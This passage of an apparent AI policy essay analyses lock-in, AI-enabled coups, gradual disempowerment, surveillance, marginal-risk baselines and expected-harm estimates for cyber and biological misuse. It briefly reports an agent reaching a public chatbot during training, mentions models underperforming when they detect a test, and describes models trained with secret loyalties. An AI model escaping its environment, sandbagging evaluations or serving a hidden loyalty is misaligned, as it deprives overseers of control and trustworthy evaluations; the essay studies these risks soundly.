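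The argument for lock-in is about what is technically possible, and nobody has observed a case. Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* calls the blog's own discussion of societies that stay stable for billions of years "pretty hand-wavy". A reader of Forethought's *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* objected that designing new beings and letting people modify themselves would make society less stable. MacAskill would answer that people who can choose their own preferences can also choose never to change them, as a zealot might make his faith unshakeable. Some people could keep changing while others fix their preferences, and the outcome would then depend on which group holds power.

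An AGI that enforced a constitution for a million years would have to follow its designers' intentions almost perfectly, and developers cannot get this from current systems. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, describes an OpenAI agent that reached a public chatbot service during a training task, one of a series of security incidents before the company paused training. The unreliability of current systems is only limited reassurance, because developers everywhere are working to make AI more obedient, and the methods that would keep an AGI safe under a decent government would also make it obey a bad one.

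### Seizure of power by a small group

A regime has to gain power before it can entrench itself. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could let one person or a small group take over a country with working checks on power. Anyone who attempts a coup today has to persuade other people to join in or stand aside. AI systems that could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers would make their cooperation unnecessary.

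Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways AI might enable a coup. A head of state could insist that military and government AI systems obey him personally and then order them to ignore a court or an election result. Someone inside an AI company could train a model with a secret loyalty, which later models might inherit if the company used the first one to build them. Or a small group could have sole use of systems far better than anyone else's at strategy, weapons design or cyberattack. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that AI systems refuse to help with coups, that independent auditors look for secret loyalties, and that no small group has exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

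A coup can succeed without producing lock-in. Many juntas fall within a few years, often to another coup by other officers. An AI-enabled coup would differ because the machines that replaced the soldiers would remain under the same person's control afterwards.

The danger of lock-in depends more on who controls a system than on what it can do. This conflicts with rules against misuse, because a regulator worried about terrorists wants as few people as possible to have a dangerous capability, while one worried about coups wants several independent groups to have it. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* rejects both a world in which any malicious individual could easily harm millions and one in which a single company or an oligopoly controls the economy. A list of vetted users reduces both dangers if the users are independent of each other and can find out what the others are doing.

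### A slow loss of human influence

Humans could also lose power without anyone seizing it. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they cannot function without human participation. Firms need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people repeat them. If AI systems could fill these roles more cheaply, institutions would have less reason to take people into account.

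Kulveit and colleagues think humanity could permanently lose the ability to steer its own future without a coup or an AI system that rebels. In one possible sequence, firms that replace staff with AI undercut those that don't, so wages shrink as a share of income. The state then collects more of its revenue from AI companies and less from workers, which gives officials more reason to listen to the companies. Citizens can still vote, but AI systems write most of the news they read and most of the laws their representatives pass. Officials who want to slow this down are told that rival countries will pull ahead, and every step looks sensible to whoever takes it.

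Property rights exist because states enforce them, and a state that no longer needed its citizens would be under less pressure to do so. This weakens the objection that people would still own the AI companies and could still vote to tax them. Oil-rich countries offer a rough comparison. Many are autocracies that depend little on taxing their people, but Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a state depends less on its citizens' taxes, but nobody knows whether they could survive if citizens lost every other kind of leverage too.

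This route is harder to regulate than a coup because its cause is the general ability to replace people cheaply rather than any particular capability. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, counts gradual loss of control among six catastrophic risks from AI, but notes that frontier companies' capability assessments are typically based on sudden loss of control, cyberattack and weapons of mass destruction. Chin's definition of catastrophic risk covers severe disruption of the global political order as well as millions of deaths, so gradual disempowerment could qualify even if it killed nobody.

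### Five questions about a capability

These mechanisms suggest a test that a regulator can apply to one capability at a time.

| Subject | What the regulator asks | Answer that points towards lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | What would normally bring this state to an end, and does the capability prevent it? | The state no longer depends on a mortal leader or on willing enforcers, and has no strong rivals |
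| Reversibility | Could a later government that wanted to undo it do so? | Undoing it would take decades, or needs skills and institutions that no longer exist |
| Dependence on the capability | Would the same state arise, and last as long, without it? | The capability removes an obstacle that nothing else removes |
| Resistance | Could the people it harms still vote, organise, strike, leave or refuse orders? | They could not, or the regime would stop them before they began |
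| Badness | How much worse is it than what would otherwise have happened? | People with very different values agree that it is much worse |

A state of affairs can last a long time without being dangerous. Britain has driven on the left for centuries, but Parliament could change this, as Sweden's government did in 1967. A reassuring answer about persistence, dependence or badness is therefore enough to rule out lock-in as a reason for a ban, although the capability may still deserve one on other grounds.

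Assessors have to consider the answers on reversibility and resistance together. A dictator may be able to abolish his secret police quickly, but that does not help his victims if they cannot make him do it. After gradual disempowerment, by contrast, voters might all want human officials back in charge but find that no one alive knows how to do the work.

### Surveillance of a whole population

A system could combine camera footage, phone locations, payments and private messages into a constantly updated file on every resident, then flag the people most likely to oppose the government.

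History is mildly reassuring about whether a bad regime would persist. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 full-time employees and many more informants in a country of 16 million. The regime still fell in 1989, after the Soviet Union stopped supporting it and the security forces in Leipzig did not shoot at demonstrators. The Stasi could identify the government's opponents, but the government still needed people to act on that information.

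A calculation with invented numbers shows why this comfort might not last. Suppose a dictatorship has a 2% chance of falling each year, so that it lasts 50 years on average, and that chance comes from the four sources below.

| What brings the regime down | Chance per year | What removes the risk |
|---|---|---|
| A struggle over the succession | 0.8% | An AGI that preserves the ruler's goals |
| A plot by officers or officials | 0.6% | Surveillance removes half, robot soldiers the other half |
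| A popular uprising | 0.4% | Surveillance |
| Foreign pressure or defeat | 0.2% | None of these |

Surveillance alone lowers the regime's yearly risk of collapse from 2% to 1.3%, which raises its average duration from 50 years to 77. If the regime already has robot soldiers and an AGI that preserves its goals, the yearly risk without surveillance is 0.9% and the average duration is 111 years. Adding surveillance then lowers the risk to 0.2% and raises the average to 500 years, a gain of 389 years instead of 27. A regulator who tested the three capabilities separately would find that each prolonged the regime by a few decades at most, and would miss that together they prolong it by 450 years.

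Surveillance of an entire population depends on AI. Cameras and phones already collect most of the data. The Stasi lacked enough people to listen to every call and read every letter, and AI removes that limit. But surveillance would matter less to a regime that could design its subjects to be loyal, so it is most dangerous before such methods exist.

Surveillance is physically easy to reverse, since a new government could switch the system off on its first day, but the files and the temptation to use them would remain. Of the five answers, the one on resistance is the worst. People correct abuses by talking to journalists, going to court, forming parties and marching, and a government that can see these efforts being planned can stop them before they start. It may not need to arrest anyone, because people who know that someone is reading their messages become careful about what they write.

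The harm a surveillance system does depends on who controls it. An accountable government might use it to catch murderers, and citizens would lose a great deal of privacy but keep the power to vote the government out. Under a tyrant, they would lose both. Surveillance systems usually outlive the governments that build them, so it is sensible for a regulator to assume that somebody worse will eventually control the system.

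On this test, the dangerous capability is the continuous identification of likely opponents across a whole population by a state whose enforcers are, or soon could be, machines. Searching for one named suspect with a judge's permission falls far short of this. Yet surveillance is missing from both ARI's list and the areas of agreement among frontier companies that Chin reports.

### Pathogens and cyberattack

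An AI capability that helps people make pathogens is unlikely to cause lock-in directly, because killing people with a pathogen does not give the attacker control over the survivors. A group that alone had both a lethal virus and its vaccine might try to rule by threat, but it would still need enforcers, and it would lose its advantage once someone else made the vaccine. The capability could lead to lock-in mainly through what governments might do to prevent an attack.

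Autonomous cyberattack is more useful for taking power than for keeping it. If a country's soldiers are robots, whoever can break into their control systems may capture an army without firing a shot. Holding on to power that way is harder, because defenders repair the flaws they find and dissidents can learn to attack computers too. To answer the dependence question, evaluators therefore need to know whether one group is far ahead of everybody else. A permanent regime could not easily rely on a cyber capability that many rival groups share, even though that capability may do a lot of damage.

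### OpenAI's proposal for limits on superintelligence

A rule could limit how capable AI becomes overall, as well as specific capabilities. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by its chief executive Sam Altman, its president Greg Brockman and the company. It proposes limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, becomes relative to people. OpenAI's stated reason is to preserve human control, not to prevent extinction. It says AI should "maximize human empowerment and ensure that people remain in control of the future", and gives this as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit it.

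Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that under the proposal, the limits would change as confidence in safety techniques grew, and developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI believes that even a perfectly aligned system, one that does what people intend, may be impossible for people to control if it is far beyond their understanding. In a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces, Altman added that the limits could also rise as human abilities grow, and that society would have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become.

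OpenAI wants to base the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. A lower score means better prediction. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for using it to compare developers' models. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that the logarithm of OpenAI's score has fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8. The same article quotes Google DeepMind researchers as saying that a low score does not prove accuracy, and Microsoft's AI chief as saying that different companies' scores are not directly comparable. InfoCom reports that Pachocki accepts that comparison is difficult and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. It adds that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures.

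Nobody has set a first limit or a date, and OpenAI leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary that borrows OpenAI's title, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh on the principle, because a limit that rises only after developers prove their safeguards could hold them back for years if someone other than the developers judged the proof. Without such a judge, Downes is right. OpenAI's decision in September to pause training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it calls a "real competitive cost", is some evidence of good faith, but OpenAI chose when to stop and could choose when to resume.

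Judged by the five questions, the proposal mainly protects people's ability to correct an AI system too advanced for them to understand. It does much less to prevent coups. In September Altman named two ways AI could go very badly, loss of control to AI and the concentration of power in one person or company, and a cap on capability addresses only the first. A dictator could use an army of permitted systems just as well. A cap also might not prevent gradual disempowerment, because AI could replace people by being good enough and cheaper, even if it isn't smarter than they are.

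### Which lasting states are bad?

People disagree about what a bad future is. Forethought uses the example of the United States or China becoming the dominant world power after superintelligence is created. MacAskill expects the outcome to affect the very long run, but Americans and Chinese would disagree about which one to prevent. A regulator who treated the other side's victory as a bad lock-in could justify almost anything to prevent it.

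Evaluators can judge a regime partly by whether people could correct it, without first deciding whether its values are right. A communist and a libertarian each have reason to oppose a government that no one could remove, since neither can be sure of running it. This argument will not persuade someone who is certain that his values are right and that his side will win. The test also assumes that openness to change is good, which is itself a value judgment.

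Ordinary constitutions are also partly meant to make change difficult. Germany's Basic Law forbids amendments that would abolish its protection of human dignity or its democratic order, and few people consider this a threat to humanity. It differs from a constitution enforced by AGI mainly because people can still resist it. German judges and police officers can refuse to apply the law, citizens can campaign for a new constitution, and each generation decides again whether to obey. If AGI enforced the same text, people would not have these options.

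Still, using AI to enforce an agreement is not always objectionable. MacAskill thinks two countries might both gain from a treaty enforced by AGIs, because it could spare them a war. Such a treaty does well on the test if it expires after a fixed period or if the parties can end it together. If neither is possible, even a good treaty is risky, because the parties could not end it if someone later discovered a serious flaw.

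### Slow harms and the missing trigger

A legal duty usually begins when something happens, such as a company finishing a model or a model passing a test. Gradual disempowerment has no such event. If AI systems take over 2% of official decisions each year, citizens do not lose control in any particular year, and the officials who could have reversed the loss may be gone by the time it is obvious. Sceptics can also object that the same reasoning would have counted against every earlier wave of automation.

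A regulator can watch for abilities that people have lost to AI instead of waiting for the harm. A rule can require someone to check every year whether a ministry could still function for a month with its AI systems switched off, and whether the army would obey an unlawful order if every human officer refused to pass it on. Both questions can be answered today. Earlier automation did not raise them in the same way, because the state still needed people to run it. Chin similarly recommends that regulators address risks of this kind through structural constraints that prevent harm, since tracing a single chain of cause and effect will not work.

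The weakness of an annual review is that a government may be comfortable with the dependence it finds. But somebody would at least have to say so in public every year. A review also suits the evidence better than a ban, because it is hard to say which capability a ban would cover.

### When enforcement is itself the danger

A worldwide ban needs worldwide enforcement, which could create the kind of regime the ban was meant to prevent. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. If a single person could make a city-destroying weapon in a kitchen, ordinary policing would come too late. Bostrom argues that civilisation might then need extremely effective preventive policing, and strong global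 governance to stop states from causing the disaster themselves. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones monitored by AI systems, and recognises that a tyrant could use such a system.

Caplan worried that measures meant to prevent a catastrophe could themselves lead to lasting totalitarianism. He guessed that there was a 5% chance of a totalitarian world government arising within the next thousand years and lasting for at least another thousand. He put the chance at 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and at 25% if it fell to one. These are one economist's guesses, but his reason for the difference is plausible. A world state has no neighbours to defeat it, take in its refugees or show its subjects that life could be better.

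Someone who takes Bostrom's black ball seriously can answer that a small chance of tyranny is better than near-certain devastation. That would be a good argument if the regulator knew that the capability was a black ball and that nothing milder would work, but both claims need evidence. Milder options are often better than they appear. Inspectors could enforce a ban on training very powerful models mostly by checking large data centres, which are few and easy to find. They would have little need to enter people's homes, just as monitors can detect nuclear tests without doing so. Several countries could share the inspections, and the inspectors' powers could expire unless governments renewed them.

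Those options no longer work once a dangerous model is small enough to run on a home computer and its weights are public. Enforcement would then mean searching private machines, and the regulator should judge the enforcement system by the same five questions as the capability it is meant to control. Inspecting data centres does well on those questions, but reading everybody's messages to find an illegal model does not, because it requires the form of surveillance that would be most useful to a permanent dictatorship.

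## Estimating how much harm a capability adds

A ban on an AI capability can prevent only the harm that would not have happened without that capability. Many ransomware attackers who used a chatbot would have succeeded anyway, since criminals broke into computers long before AI could help them. A regulator who blamed AI for all of these attacks would end up banning tools that made little difference. Counting only past harm can also lead a regulator to underestimate a capability. Nobody has killed millions of people with an engineered pathogen, but a capability that made such an attack more likely would still add a lot of expected harm.

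To estimate how much harm a capability adds, a regulator has to describe a hypothetical world in the same year, with the same criminals but without the capability. The baseline is whatever else that world contains.

### The choice of baseline

AI companies measure added harm against different baselines, and sometimes against none. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared the written thresholds of three companies. Google DeepMind compares cyberattacks with what attackers could do without generative AI. OpenAI compares biological threats with what a novice could do using the tools of 2021, but its cyber threshold names no baseline. OpenAI also considers what other developers have released when it assesses what it calls "marginal risk".

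Suppose that with a new model, attackers would carry out 60 successful attacks of some serious kind each year. The table uses invented numbers to show how much of that total the model adds.

| Baseline | Attacks per year without the new model | Attacks the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| No generative AI | 20 | 40 |
| Today's search engines | 30 | 30 |
| The best rival model already released | 55 | 5 |

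Search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results, so the search-engine baseline, which used to be the same as having no AI, now includes some help from a model.

Measuring a model's added harm against the best rival model allows risk to creep up. If a regulator approves any release that adds no more than five attacks a year to what the best existing model already makes possible, the first release can raise the total from 20 to 25, which becomes the baseline for the next. After ten such releases there are 70 attacks a year, though every developer has followed the rule. Two companies can keep raising the total this way indefinitely, each citing the other's last model as the reason its own is safe.

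Developers tend to compare their models with rivals. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that its downloadable model refuses or deflects 88.9% of harmful requests, the highest rate among the open-weight models that best combine refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones. This comparison is useful to someone choosing between those models, but it doesn't show a regulator how much harm any of them adds.

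Still, the rival baseline is sometimes correct. If a rival has published its model's weights, nobody can recall them, and banning the new model would prevent only five attacks a year. If the rival model runs on its owner's servers, the regulator can restrict both models and prevent many more attacks. A rule that binds every developer should therefore leave out of its baseline any model it could withdraw. Anthropic's complaint in June that other public models could do what Fable 5 did was a good argument against an order aimed at Anthropic alone, but it would have been a poor one against a rule for the whole industry.

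A regulator can stop the creep by fixing the baseline at a particular year, or by keeping a running total of added harm and refusing releases once it reaches a limit. With a running total, the last developer to apply is refused because of harm that earlier developers mostly caused, so the regulator would also need the power to reopen old approvals.

### A formula for expected harm

Engineers have long estimated the risk of accidents too rare to count by breaking them into smaller events. Jackson and colleagues trace the method to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which estimated the chance of a catastrophic nuclear accident from the chances of the component failures that could lead to one. Anterola and colleagues do something similar for the deliberate misuse of AI. For each route an attacker might take, they multiply three quantities:

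Expected harm = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. They calculate this with AI and without it, subtract, and add up the differences over all the routes:

Added harm = sum over routes of (N_AI × P_AI × h_AI − N_0 × P_0 × h_0)

The subscript 0 marks the baseline. Finally, they multiply by a number, s, for the release condition. This number is 1 for public access through the developer's servers and less than 1 if access is limited, and it can be more than 1 if the weights are downloadable.

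The formula separates three claims that people often confuse: that a model makes each attack more likely to succeed, that it leads more people to try, and that it makes each successful attack more destructive. Each claim needs its own evidence. A benchmark score alone cannot establish added harm, because a test of ability provides evidence mostly about P.

### The cyber estimate

Anterola and colleagues apply the formula to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, assuming the public had full access to it. Their baseline is a world without AI in which cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They take this estimate from Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, who reviewed 27 earlier estimates and scaled up surveys of British businesses and American individuals. It includes spending on defence but not stolen intellectual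 property. The $16.6 billion in losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2024 is a sensible lower bound.

They then divide the $500 billion among ten routes. For stolen passwords, they assume 80 million attempts a year, a 10% success rate and $10,000 of harm per success, which comes to $80 billion. AI adds 20% more attempts, or 16 million, of which 12% succeed. The added harm on this route is 16 million × 0.12 × $10,000, or $19.2 billion.

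Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in six of ten tries, so they give the additional attacks on large companies a 60% chance of success. The table groups their ten routes by type of attacker.

| Attackers and typical routes | Baseline harm per year | Harm added by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-skill criminals: stolen passwords, common malware | $120 billion | $26.4 billion |
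| Organised fraud and ransomware against smaller firms | $140 billion | $23.25 billion |
| Skilled intruders: ransomware and data theft at large firms | $150 billion | $18.0 billion |
| Elite intruders: unknown flaws, compromised suppliers | $60 billion | $0.24 billion |
| State-level attackers: infrastructure, national compromise | $30 billion | $0.01 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

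The paper estimates that effective exposure would have to fall to about 1.5% of public access to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. Effective exposure is the share of the harm under public access that remains once the developer has limited who can use the model and how. The 1.5% figure implies that public access would add about $66.7 billion of harm a year ($1 billion ÷ 0.015). The paper's appendix gives $67.9 billion, and the difference is due to rounding, since $1 billion is 1.47% of that amount.

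In the same model, measuring a release against a rival's AI can hide much of the harm it adds. The added harm is $55.9 billion with GPT-5.5, which completed the simulated attack in two of ten tries, and $49.9 billion with earlier models that never completed it. If a rival had already released a model as capable as GPT-5.5, a developer could therefore claim that Mythos Preview added only $12 billion. A regulator who allowed $15 billion per release would have approved both the step from the earlier models to GPT-5.5 and the step from GPT-5.5 to Mythos Preview.

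### How far to trust the figure

Anterola and colleagues describe their parameter values as their own priors, chosen to illustrate the method, and warn against using them to decide on releases without independent checks. Outside evidence supports the $500 billion total but not its division among the ten routes, because they chose the figures for the routes to add up to the total. The division implies more than one national-scale compromise a year at $10 billion each, without any help from AI, which looks high.

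The values of s are also guesses. The estimated added harm is $135.8 billion for downloadable weights, $39.3 billion for a public model with safety filters, and $0.32 billion if only vetted users have access. The last figure is below $1 billion because of the assumption that vetting would keep out almost all low-skill criminals, and nobody has measured whether it does.

Some of the simplifications make the estimate too low. The calculation counts only additional attempts and assumes that existing attackers don't become more successful. If attackers in the first three groups of the table all reached the success rates assumed for the new attempts, the estimate would rise by another $96.5 billion, to about $164 billion. An autonomous system might also launch attacks at machine speed. N would then depend on computing power rather than the number of criminals, and the assumed 20% increase in attempts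 could be far too low.

Other simplifications push the estimate up. One is treating a simulated network like a real company. When Anterola and colleagues instead multiply estimated success rates for each phase of such an intrusion, they get 8.4% rather than 60%, which lowers the total to about $52 billion. They also assume that defenders get no benefit from AI. If better defences cancelled half the harm from the two lower-skill groups, the total would be $43.1 billion, and cancelling all of it would still leave about $18 billion.

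We can have little confidence in the precise total, but more in the conclusion about public access. Even with the lowest baseline, $100 billion a year, added harm would be $13.6 billion. Exposure would have to fall to about 7% of its level under public access with that baseline, and to about 0.7% with a baseline of $1 trillion.

A more serious difficulty is that the $1 billion threshold applies to single incidents, while Anterola and colleagues' own figure is, as they acknowledge, a yearly total. They take the threshold from SB 53, a 2025 California law that defines catastrophic risk partly by damage above that amount from one incident. Most of their total comes from small crimes, including 1.92 million extra password thefts at $10,000 each, which do great damage together but are not catastrophes individually.

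Anterola and colleagues' inputs give a very different answer for single incidents. Only two of the ten routes, disruption of critical infrastructure and national-scale compromise, have an average harm above $1 billion. By their estimates, AI adds about 0.0026 successes a year on those routes, or one every 380 years. This understates the danger somewhat, since an attack through a widely used supplier does $500 million of harm on average and some would do much more. But a regulator who wants to prevent catastrophes, rather than crime in general, needs the bottom rows of the table, which contain the weakest guesses. Anterola and colleagues simply assume that Mythos Preview gives little help to states' most ambitious operations.

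Because of this uncertainty, they do not rest their proposed cyber threshold on the dollar figures, and base it on the simulated attack itself.

### Why biology gets no figure

Anterola and colleagues use the same formula for biological attacks, measuring harm in casualties instead of dollars, but decline to assign values to its terms. For cybercrime, researchers can use incident records to identify bad estimates of N, P or h. There have been effectively no sophisticated biological attacks in modern times, so researchers have no attempts to count, no observed success rate and only hypothetical death tolls. Experts can estimate these values, but there is no record of past attacks to check them against.

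An attacker must complete several stages, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each stage. If, for illustration, planning has a 50% chance of success and the physical work has a 1% chance, the overall chance is 0.5%. Flawless advice on planning would raise it only to 1%. Current tests mostly measure knowledge relevant to planning, where models already score near the ceiling, while there are few good tests of the hands-on stages.

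The difficulty of the physical work is a weaker safeguard than it appears. If an attacker can try two independent ways past a stage, each with a 10% chance of working, the chance of getting past it is 19%. Laboratory automation and biological design software may also turn tasks that need manual skill into tasks that need information, which AI can help provide.

Trials could supply some of the missing evidence, but the results that Anterola and colleagues found are hard to reconcile. In Anthropic's own trials, plans scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Claude Opus 4.5. The company then judged the next version slightly less helpful. The trials used small samples and reported no confidence intervals, and a model may perform below its ability if it detects a test.

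### A laboratory trial with novices

The best direct evidence comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. A randomly chosen 77 could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet, and the researchers blocked AI summaries in their search results.

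The participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus that researchers use to carry genes into cells. Participants received goals but no protocols, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 (6.6%) in the internet group, who had no AI. The AI group usually did a little better on individual tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

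After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of any benefit at 85.5%. This analysis deserves less weight because it was post hoc, not the planned main test. It would also be wrong to multiply 1.42 by itself for each step of a longer process, since the model's estimate for the three core tasks together was 1.32.

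### What the null result can rule out

The trial is evidence against the strongest fears about the models of mid-2025. If those models had turned most novices into competent virologists, far more than four people would have finished. Hong and colleagues designed the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, but the actual rates were much lower.

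The trial cannot rule out a smaller effect that would still matter. With so few successes, different outcomes for one or two people could have reversed the result. The 95% interval for the main comparison runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting success by three quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A rough calculation suggests that detecting a doubling from 6.6% with 80% reliability would take around 300 people in each group, about four times as many as the trial had. *BioTIER* (2026), which tests whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, also notes that failures in both groups weakened the trial.

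In the expected-harm formula, doubling the probability P doubles the expected harm, however small P was. A regulator worried about an attack that could kill a million people can't dismiss a possible doubling of P just because one trial didn't detect it.

The trial also measured only part of the formula. It could not show whether AI leads more people to attempt an attack, or whether it helps trained biologists more than beginners. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some tasks, so completing every task did not show that a participant could make a weapon on their own.

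### Evidence since the trial

A later reanalysis weakens the evidence that hands-on skill will always be the barrier. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at the biosecurity group SecureBio and the think tank RAND reexamined the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks. The original records suggested that 56 people in the AI group had chosen suitable materials for the DNA task but only 12 of them had succeeded, which pointed to trouble at the laboratory bench. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination of materials and a method that could have worked. This raises the success rate among people with a workable approach from 21% to 41%.

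Bad advice from the models was part of the reason. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, said in the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with poorly written questions, so they think a new trial could find a larger effect. It might not, because they cannot know how many of the people who chose wrongly would have failed in the lab anyway.

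The effect is already much larger on computer-based work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study of eight sets of tasks in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Novices may also fail to use a model's full abilities. Hindustan Times reports that on a test of virology troubleshooting, experts averaged 22% and novices with AI averaged 28%, but the latest models working alone scored between 55% and 61%.

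Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. Until someone does, regulators should treat 1.42 as an estimate for outdated systems and expect the current figure to be higher by an unknown amount. A threshold would rely too heavily on the trial if it assumed no effect, or if it applied the 4.16 from computer tasks to laboratory work.

### Harms without attempts or past frequencies

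The formula suits crimes that many people attempt and some complete. It doesn't suit lock-in, because a government that watches its whole population builds one system rather than making a certain number of attempts per year. The harm depends mainly on how long the regime lasts and what would otherwise have ended it. A regulator could count the many past coup attempts, but not how many would have led to permanent rule if the plotters had had robot soldiers.

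Adding up the harm from separate routes also leaves out how one capability can make another far more dangerous. In the previous section's hypothetical dictatorship, for example, robot soldiers made surveillance far more dangerous. Published work on risk models mostly avoids lock-in. Jackson and colleagues model only catastrophic misuse and some forms of losing control of AI, and Anterola and colleagues don't use expected harm at all for AI that automates AI research, because it has no precedent.

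Human extinction has no past frequency. Humanity's survival so far is poor evidence that the risk is low, because nobody would be here to record the alternative and much of the technology is new. Any number for P must therefore come from an argument about how extinction would happen. Breakthrough Journal, a magazine sceptical of AI doom, calls for closer scrutiny of such arguments and their arithmetic. It cites a 2025 RAND study that ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few warheads, but found it plausible that AI could secretly make enough greenhouse gas to kill everyone. The magazine asks why an AI able to take over that much industry could not also build more warheads. This is a fair objection to the study's consistency, but resolving it could raise the estimate as easily as lower it.

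Assessors can report the harm a capability adds more honestly as a broad band than as a point estimate. Jackson and colleagues describe a method by Wisakanto and others in which assessors trace the steps from a system's abilities to a harm, place the risk in a band and write down every assumption. For surveillance, an assessor might record that the risk of a lasting dictatorship stays in a low band only as long as soldiers can refuse orders. If the army later replaced soldiers with robots, the regulator would know which estimate to revise.

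## Weighing a small chance of catastrophe against large benefits

A regulator needs to consider the lives a capability may save as well as the harm it adds. Suppose an AI system designs vaccines and drugs. Each year it is used, it has a 90% chance of saving 100,000 people, or 90,000 in expectation. It also has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of enabling an attack that kills a billion people, or 100,000 expected deaths. These numbers are invented, and chosen so that the expected values are close. Assume for simplicity that the regulator can only allow the capability or ban it.

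### Expected value

The expected-value rule is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, add up the results and choose the option with the highest total. If the annual chance of a catastrophe that kills 1 billion people is 1 in 10,000, allowing the capability causes 100,000 expected deaths a year and saves 90,000 lives, so the rule narrowly forbids it. If the chance is 1 in 20,000, expected deaths fall to 50,000, and the rule permits the capability because it saves a net 40,000 lives a year. The break-even point is about 1 in 11,000 (90,000 ÷ 1 billion). No existing method of estimating such risks could distinguish 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 20,000.

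The rule needs a probability for every outcome and a common unit for comparing them. It also treats a billion deaths in one disaster as no worse than a billion separate deaths, although a disaster on that scale would wreck the societies the survivors depend on.

### A fixed limit on tolerable risk

Industrial safety regulators often set a limit on risk that no benefit can override. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), a policy document from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, divides risks into three regions. Regulators rule out a risk in the top region whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity. They tolerate a risk in the middle region if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable. They usually require no further action on a risk in the bottom region.

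For a member of the public, the top region starts at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year and the bottom region at 1 in a million. HSE has a separate limit for disasters. An accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE derived this limit from the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements.

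Applied literally, the disaster limit permits our capability, since a chance of 1 in 10,000 is below the limit of 1 in 5,000. That is absurd for a billion deaths. The limit is for fifty deaths, and HSE expects people to adjust it for other death tolls. The simplest way is to keep the expected number of deaths per year constant. Fifty deaths at 1 in 5,000 a year is 0.01 expected deaths a year, so a disaster that kills a billion people would have to be rarer than 1 in 100 billion a year. Nobody could show that any technology meets that limit.

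The limit on individual risk does not help either, because it is the same whether a billion people die in scattered accidents or in one catastrophe. A billion people is about an eighth of humanity, so the average person's risk is 1 in 80,000 a year, well inside the tolerable region.

HSE warns that its disaster limit applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit even risks such as a burst dam or a crowd crush. The limit also has less force than its reputation suggests. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major chemical hazards, states that its policy is not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks, meaning risks of many deaths at once. An AI regulator can copy the three regions but would have to choose its own numbers.

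### The least bad worst case

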